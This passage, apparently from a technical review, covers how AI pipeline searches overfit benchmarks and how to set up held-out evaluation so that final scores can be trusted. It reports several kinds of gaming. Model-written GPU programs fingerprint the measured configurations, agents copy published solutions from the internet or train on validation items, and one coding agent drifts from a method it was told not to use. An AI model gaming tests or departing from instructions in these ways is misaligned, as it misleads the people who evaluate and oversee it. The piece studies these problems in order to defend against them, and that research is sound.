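Exploits can also appear when nobody asks for a high score by any means. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up small programs for a graphics processor. Ten tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised the current best program, and the new version replaced it if it scored better on a fixed set of configurations, typically three. A configuration is a particular problem size, set of parameters or type of input data. After the search, Gallego timed the final program on one configuration that the search had never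 measured.

Of the 53 winners that were at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 did not reach 5% on the held-out configuration. Gallego traced the cause of each failure. Speeds in the examples are multiples of the original program's speed.

| Cause | Winners | Example, measured | Same program, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured configurations, neglected elsewhere | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
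| Wrong results in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 | wrong result |
| Method suited only to the measured sizes or data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room left for a speed-up | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Many of these programs checked which configuration they were running on and took a faster path for the ones being measured. Gallego calls this fingerprinting. The task descriptions required code that would work for any configuration, and the programs mostly met that requirement, since their other paths were slow but gave correct results. One of the nine programs in the first row had no such check, so an auditor searching the code for suspicious conditions would have missed it. Its rewritten subroutine doubled the speed in the measured mode but ran at a third of the original speed in the held-out mode, because of how the processor's memory filled up.

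These programs failed the final test because it used a configuration outside the measured set. Most of the speed-ups would still have appeared on fresh random inputs at the old configurations. Four more winners passed only by fingerprinting the held-out configuration too, which three task descriptions had disclosed by mistake.

Gallego reran those three tasks with and without the disclosure, using all three models. Removing the disclosure eliminated every fingerprint that had relied on it. The number of winners that passed the held-out test hardly changed, at seven of nine with the disclosure and eight of nine without, so most of the leaked details weren't needed to pass. In one case they were needed, and without them the held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. GPT-5.5 still prepared one program for an undisclosed held-out value, because that value is a published standard.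 The program's speed-up was real, but the case shows that keeping a test value secret is of little use when it comes from a short public list.

A wide range of possible values gives more protection. Suppose a program can single out at most L configurations by name, and doing so changes its score on each by at most σ. If the likeliest configuration has probability p and the search measures N random ones, Gallego proves that

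expected overfitting gap ≤ 2σL · √(p/N).

When thousands of problem sizes are about equally likely, p is tiny, so a program gains almost nothing by naming a few of them. The bound doesn't cover programs that adapt to a range of sizes or to the statistics of the data, such as those in the third row of the table.

The 30% failure rate is rough. Gallego used one type of chip and ran one search for each pair of task and model. An AI auditor classified the causes, and a second auditor, run without the first one's verdicts, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one produced a similar held-out slowdown through a different fingerprint, and another didn't reproduce its original speed-up.

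### What the model already knows or can look up

The certificate remains correct when a pipeline exploits the benchmark, but not when there is contamination, meaning that a model has had access to the test tasks or their solutions. The guarantees assume that the search gets all its information about the held-out tasks from its queries. A model trained on those tasks violates this assumption before the first query.

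Suppose a model remembers the solutions to 20% of a public benchmark's tasks and can solve half of the others. It scores 20 + 80 × 0.5 = 60%, but would solve only 50% of newly written tasks. The extra 10 points use none of the bit budget. If the team splits the benchmark at random, the remembered tasks spread evenly over the validation set and the sealed test set, so the model scores 60% on both and comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the problem. A search could widen the gap between benchmark scores and scores on new tasks by keeping changes that happen to help the model recall solutions. Contamination can also come from the model that edits the pipeline, even if the model that attempts the tasks has never seen them. This may have happened on ALFWorld.

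OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and compares this to giving students the exam questions and answers in advance. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct repairs. A model that remembers the official repair could have an advantage on such tests over one that writes a different, equally good repair.

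Agents can also find answers while they work. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a flaw in the automated scoring. Some agents in NIST's logs from Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, searched the internet for published solutions. At least 0.3% of the logs contained a success obtained by cheating, so the effect on the average score may have been small. It can be larger elsewhere. In one case NIST cites, blocking access to the site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. NIST also reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified found later versions of the code in the repositories' history.

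None of this passes through the scoring interface, so limiting the scores or adding noise to them can't prevent it. The same is true when the search's workspace contains validation items, as it did for the agents that trained on them in Bertran and colleagues' study. AI reviewers find shortcuts more reliably when they have the intended solutions, but publishing those solutions makes further contamination more likely. NIST suggests that benchmark developers could share the solutions only on request.

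### Held-out sets built by a different process

A test set can reveal an exploit if its makers didn't reproduce the regularity behind it. The simplest approach is to keep the tasks and change how the benchmark presents them. Zhu and colleagues do this and measure how much of the winner's gain disappears:

lost gain = (winner − baseline, original version) − (winner − baseline, changed version).

In the multiple-choice example, shuffling the options would reduce the gain by (82 − 52) − (52 − 52) = 30 points. Comparing gains matters because a change in presentation may also make the tasks harder for the baseline.

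Zhu and colleagues tested this on 208 synthetic accounting tasks in which they had planted shortcuts. An existing search method, HarnessEvolve, gained 11.7 points over the baseline with the shortcuts in place and 3.0 points without them. The 95% interval for the difference between these gains is 2.4 to 14.9 points. Removing the shortcuts also lowered the baseline score from 82% to 15%, so the model had been using them before any search began. On real software tasks, changing the format of the issue text and the order of fields in the tools' output reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 points. That test had only 21 tasks with five attempts each, so the reduction amounts to five of 105 attempts.

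A separate benchmark changes more at once, including regularities that nobody has thought of. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that earlier studies found gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks or other benchmarks. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to tune a pipeline on 100 software tasks, then ran it on 113 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. The pipeline had improved on the first set, but on DeepSWE it scored 69.0%, below the baseline's 73.2%. Attempts that failed with the baseline but succeeded with the tuned pipeline added 12.7 points, while attempts that changed from success to failure subtracted 16.8. With that many changed outcomes, the difference has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so this loss could be chance.

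*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports transfer tests between two secure-coding benchmarks. Pipelines that Meta-Harness had tuned on either benchmark scored below the untuned baseline on the other, at 39.3% against 42.9% and 36.7% against 46.7%. These percentages would fit sets of 28 and 30 tasks, so the losses would be one task and three tasks. The paper's own search method stores general changes separately from benchmark-specific ones and transfers only the general ones. It gained 14.2 and 23.3 points on the same two tests.

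Testing a pipeline on a different benchmark doesn't prove whether its gain came from an exploit. The gain may disappear because instructions that suit one programming language are useless in another, and a team that will only use the first language has no reason to remove them. The gain may also persist because the two benchmarks share a simulator, a source of questions or a style of automated test, and an exploit that depends on the shared part will work on both. If both benchmarks are public, the model may have memorised parts of each.

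New benchmarks also have faults. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If a pipeline scores lower on a new benchmark like this, an exploit may have stopped working or the tests may be faulty, and the team has to read the failed attempts to find out which.

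## How should a pipeline search be set up so that its final score can be trusted?

The final score depends only on the sealed test set. If nobody scores anything on that set before the search ends, its margin for a finalist is valid no matter how badly the search overfitted the validation set. The rest of the procedure prevents the sealed set from leaking and keeps the validation feedback accurate enough for the search to find a good pipeline. Suppose the software-repair team now has 2,000 tasks.

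### State the claim, then divide the tasks

The team first writes down what it wants to claim and how large an error it can tolerate, because the claim determines which tasks to hold out. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argue in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from those its developers saw. A claim about one fixed distribution needs only unseen samples from it. If the claim must hold after changes such as a new website layout, the held-out samples should include such changes. A claim about a whole domain needs unseen kinds of task, and a claim about general-purpose agents needs unseen domains.

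The repair team wants to estimate how often its pipeline will fix further issues from the same repositories, to within about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Because the estimate covers only those repositories, the team can divide its tasks at random. For a claim about new repositories, it would keep all tasks from each repository in the same set. A sealed set of 500 tasks gives a margin of error of 6.1 points either way when the team scores one finalist. The team puts another 1,000 tasks in the validation set and leaves 500 for the search set.

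### Put the held-out tasks out of reach

The guarantees cover only information that reaches the search through the agreed answers. The team therefore keeps the held-out tasks on a separate machine that accepts a pipeline, runs it and returns only the agreed answer. Error messages, run logs and per-task costs can reveal information about the tasks, so the machine withholds them. It must also stop a running pipeline from copying task text to anywhere the search can read.

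Internet access needs limits too. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts, and used an AI model to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. The logs also revealed a data leak in one of the pipelines, and the researchers had to discard its results after paying for the runs.

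A team can avoid most of these risks by assembling the sealed set after the search ends. Shin (2026) did this for a search by AI coding agents in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, so the agents had no holdout file to find.

### Choose the feedback and fix the budgets

With 1,000 validation tasks, a 10-point margin and 95% confidence, the bit-budget formula allows 23.5 bits, or about 12 million possible candidates. The number of queries this covers depends on the reply:

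| Reply to each query | Queries covered |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 3 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 6 |
| "Improved" or "not improved" | 24 |
| The same, ending at the fifth improvement | 132 |

Noisy scores would do worse than rounded ones in a search of this length. The team chooses one-bit replies and limits the search to 132 queries and five improvements. A candidate counts as an improvement only if it passes at least 20 more of the 1,000 tasks than the current best, so that small lucky gains don't use up the five allowed improvements.

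A team that prefers exact scores can still trust its final score. Its validation scores lose their guarantee after the third query, but the margin on the sealed set remains 6.1 points. However, the search may keep edits that scored well by luck and end with a weaker pipeline. The alternative, one-bit replies, didn't hold back the research agents of Bertran and colleagues.

The team has to set both limits before the first query, and the software that returns the answers should enforce them. Shin gave the agents a written "soft" budget of about 200 experiments per run, and they ran 232, 228 and 201 in the three runs.

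### Keep one ledger

For every query, a ledger records the exact version of the candidate, who or what submitted it, the reply, and how much of each budget remains. It includes failed and abandoned candidates, because the replies to them also influenced the search. Shin's log has a row for every experiment, with a code version, a score, a short description and a label of "keep", "discard" or "crash".

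All agents, branches and restarts have to share one ledger. Suppose the team runs ten branches and gives each its own 132 queries and five improvements. If the branches never exchange information, the number of possible candidates grows only tenfold, and the margin grows from 10 points to 10.6. If they share their results, a late candidate can depend on all ten sets of replies. The numbers of possible histories then multiply instead of adding up, the total reaches about 235 bits, and the margin grows to 29 points. An engineer who reads all ten logs and edits a common prompt has the same effect as agents that exchange messages.

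A restarted search is a continuation of the old one if any part of its setup depends on earlier validation results. For example, if a team abandons a run because its candidates stopped improving and starts another with a better instruction, the new instruction already depends on the validation set.

### Stop, and score the finalists once

When either limit is reached, the search ends and the team picks its finalists, which might be the last three running bests, a cheaper variant and the original pipeline. The sealed margin is 7.3 points for five finalists, compared with 6.1 for one, and it is only 8.2 for 20. Testing a short list therefore widens the margin only slightly, and it protects the team against a last "improvement" that was mostly luck. The team can report the highest of the five scores with the 7.3-point margin.

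Comparing finalists with the baseline task by task detects smaller gains. Suppose each of five new finalists gets a different result from the baseline on 50 of the 500 sealed tasks. A finalist that beats the baseline on 34 of those 50 has shown an improvement at 95% confidence, even after a correction for five comparisons. That is a net gain of 18 tasks, or 3.6 percentage points.

The finalists should run under the same conditions, including the same compute limit. The team should also write down in advance how it will handle crashes and reruns, because rerunning only the low-scoring finalists would be another round of selection.

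These steps can't expose an exploit that works in every split, so the finalists should also be tested on tasks that someone else built. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares four research agents on benchmarks outside the one used for selection, with the same cap on cost or steps for every agent in a comparison. In one test, agents write faster code for graphics processors. An agent can tune such code to the benchmark's isolated timing run, so the researchers checked for gaming by also measuring the speed-up inside a real training run.

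### What a task buys in each set

The table shows other ways to divide the 2,000 tasks. The query counts assume one-bit replies, a stop at the fifth improvement and a 10-point validation margin.

| Search | Validation | Sealed | Validation queries | Sealed margin, one finalist | Sealed margin, five finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,250 | 500 | 457 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 1,100 | 400 | 216 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
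| 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 132 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 900 | 600 | 80 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 750 | 750 | 38 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Moving 100 tasks from validation to the sealed set narrows the final margin by about half a point but allows 52 fewer queries. Moving more tasks narrows the margin by less each time, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sealed set's size. Each validation task multiplies the number of candidates the guarantee covers by a constant factor, about 1.02 at this margin.

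No formula gives the value of a search task. The search bases its edits on the failures available to it, and with too few it may produce weak candidates or fit its edits to a handful of cases. Halving the search set would more than triple the number of queries in the example, but extra queries help little if the candidates are poor. I would take tasks from the search set only if its failures had become repetitive.

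### A gate that returns only pass or fail

Sometimes a team doesn't need a running best. It has a pipeline in use and wants to know whether a proposed replacement clears a fixed bar, such as a true score above 60%. *The Generic Holdout* describes a simple gate for this. The team explores its search set freely, proposes a candidate and runs a prearranged test on the held-out set, but learns only whether the candidate passed. It stops after s tests or k passes, whichever comes first. If the test would pass any fixed bad candidate with probability at most p, then

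Pr( any bad candidate passes ) ≤ s^k · p.

With k = 1, the search continues only while every reply is "fail", so there is just one possible candidate at each step, as if the team had written the whole list in advance. The team could write such a list by pretending that each candidate had failed and inventing the next, but it would have to invent all s candidates even if the third was good enough. The gate gives the same guarantee and lets the team stop at the first success. Each additional pass allowed multiplies the number of possible histories by at most s.

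A candidate has to score 6.2 points above the bar on 1,000 tasks if the limits are 100 tests, one pass and a 5% overall chance of error. Allowing 10,000 tests increases this margin only to 7.8 points, while allowing three passes in 100 tests increases it to 9.2.

Thresholdout uses up its budget on candidates that have overfitted the search set. The gate can reject up to s of these, and only a pass counts towards k. A pass doesn't show how good the candidate is, so the gate's inventors recommend measuring that on another small holdout. The sealed set serves that purpose here.

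They also describe a reversed version that stops after k rejections. A journal could keep held-out data in a vault and use it to check each finding that survives peer review, until it had caught a few false ones. A benchmark organiser could check leaderboard entries in the same way.

### SIREN: what does the tuning procedure deliver?

A company that will deploy one pipeline needs that pipeline's score. A researcher who compares tuning methods needs to know how good a pipeline each method produces on average, and one winner is a single outcome of that process. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define the quantity of interest for a search with budget B as

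θ(B) = expected score, on a fresh task, of the candidate that the search returns.

The expectation covers the choice of development tasks and the search's own randomness as well as the fresh task. Their method, SIREN, starts when the search has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search produced.
2. Take a separate pool of tasks and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
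3. Give each candidate a weight proportional to exp(score/τ), where the score is its average on the scoring half and τ is a chosen constant.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten random splits and average the results.

Each candidate's weight is the probability that someone following this rule would deploy it. Within a split, no task is used for both the weights and the scores.

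SIREN computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the pool. It gives the tasks random weights 2,000 times and records how the estimate changes, without rerunning the search. A task can affect the estimate directly, through the held-out scores, or indirectly, by changing which candidates get the most weight, and the bootstrap accounts for both.

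The theory assumes independent tasks, a fixed shortlist and a fixed number of splits, and it holds only approximately, for large pools. The weights also have to change smoothly with the scores, which rules out taking only the top scorer. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals built on the top scorer contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights. The guarantee is also conditional on the finished search, so it covers less than θ(B) because it leaves out how much another run's shortlist might differ.

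Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models at four budgets, using random search and DSPy, a framework that optimises prompts and worked examples. Each search left six or ten candidates, which they scored on more than 1,000 separate questions. They compared SIREN with the common practice of reporting the top candidate's score on the same questions used to select it. The errors below are in points. A verdict is correct if it matches whether tuning beat the default prompt.

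| Subject and search | Error, winner's score | Error, SIREN | Correct verdicts of 44, winner's score | Correct verdicts of 44, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 | 42 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 | 43 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 | 42 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 | 40 |

This comparison favours SIREN by design. The reference value is SIREN's own rule applied to 100,000 splits of the same recorded scores, so SIREN's small errors mainly show that ten splits are enough to approximate it. The rule also weights candidates almost equally. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, and the scores lie between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores ten points higher gets only 10.5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and much of the winner's apparent error is the real difference between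 the best candidate and an average one.

A fairer test compares each method with the fresh-data performance of the rule it describes. There, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24, and both gave the correct verdict in 165 of 176 cases. With so few candidates and so many questions, a team that deploys the top candidate can report that candidate's score with little error. SIREN is more useful for comparing tuning methods or budgets. It would need a much smaller τ to describe a team that nearly always deploys the top candidate, and that would weaken the smoothness its intervals rely on.

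### Retire a set and bring in fresh tasks

The team should retire a validation set when its budget runs out, or earlier if someone reads its tasks or a model may have trained on them. The team can then move the tasks to the search set, where the search can learn from the pipeline's failures on them.

Fresh tasks restore the guarantee because all existing candidates are fixed before anyone draws the new tasks. This holds only if the new tasks come from the distribution that the claim is about and no information about them has reached the search.

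If the ledger is complete, the team can also keep the old tasks and add new ones. For example, a team might have used all 23.5 bits on its 1,000 validation tasks and then obtained 500 more. The new tasks alone cover 33 one-bit queries at a 10-point margin if the search stops at the third improvement. A pool of all 1,500 tasks covers 210, even after counting every history that was possible in the first phase. Both figures count rescoring the current best as the first query. However, each query on the pool runs three times as many tasks as a query on the new tasks alone, and pooling doesn't help if the old tasks have leaked.

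A sealed set needs to be replaced after one use if the search continues. Five exact scores on 500 tasks can carry 45 bits, far more than the 9 bits that a 10-point margin allows, so the set's scores would no longer be guaranteed if it were reused for validation.

*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth and colleagues, 2018) proposes charging users for the data they use up. A database answers queries in rounds. When a round halts, the operator buys new data and starts another. Every query has a low price, which falls in proportion to 1/i for the i-th query, and a query that makes a round halt early has a high price, which can reach six times the round's data. Apart from an initial stock of data, the income always covers the cost of new items. A user whose M queries never cause an early halt pays for at most

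96 · (1 + ln M) / τ²

items, where τ is now the tolerated error. At 10 points, this is about 60,000 items for 200 queries and 105,000 for 20,000 queries. Users who choose their queries in advance pay little for each extra one, while adaptive users bear the cost of the data that they wear out.

Most teams couldn't write 60,000 repair tasks, but they could apply the same principle at a smaller scale. If several groups share a validation set, a group whose search uses up the budget could be responsible for writing the replacement tasks.

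### A logged search with a later holdout

Shin's paper, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, shows what can be learned from a log and a late holdout. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, searched for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. It could edit one script, and a fixed program scored each version on 65 forecast dates from 2000 to 2016. After three independent runs, Shin assembled data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 and scored the three winning methods on them. The table gives each method's forecast error relative to that of a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the average.

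| Run | Experiments | Search period | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 3 looked better than run 1 on the search period but did worse than the simple average on the holdout, where runs 1 and 2 beat every conventional method in the comparison. With only 36 quarters, none of the differences from the simple average is statistically significant. Shin also notes that the model's training may have included information about the holdout years, which no precaution in the workspace can prevent.

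The log recorded where the searches departed from their instructions. Shin had asked for a way to tune one existing method and told the agent not to combine it with others. Run 2 made the largest gains after it drifted to a different kind of method, based on ranking the forecasters and correcting their biases. Someone who saw only the final score would not have known that the winner wasn't the kind of method Shin had asked for.

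### What developers and organisers do now

Many benchmarks still lack a held-out set. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues examined 33 agent benchmarks and found that only 8 had or planned a holdout suited to how general they aimed to be. Seventeen had no holdout and no announced plan for one. Of the 18 benchmarks meant to cover a whole domain, 3 held out unseen kinds of task.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the consequences with WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points above the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks, such as reaching a user's profile by adding a preset ending to the web address. That was reasonable for their aim of handling known tasks, but the score is a poor guide to how the agent would do on other websites. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark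 designers responsible for preventing such shortcuts, since designing one benchmark well is easier than checking every agent.

Sealed sets are in regular use elsewhere. Kaggle ranks entrants on private scores, and Wang and colleagues tested their tuned pipelines on newer tasks. Published examples of mechanisms that limit feedback are mostly researchers' experiments, such as the one-bit replies of Bertran and colleagues and the replayed Kaggle contest of Blum and Hardt. It is unclear whether any AI developer or benchmark organiser routinely uses Thresholdout, the Ladder or a bit budget.
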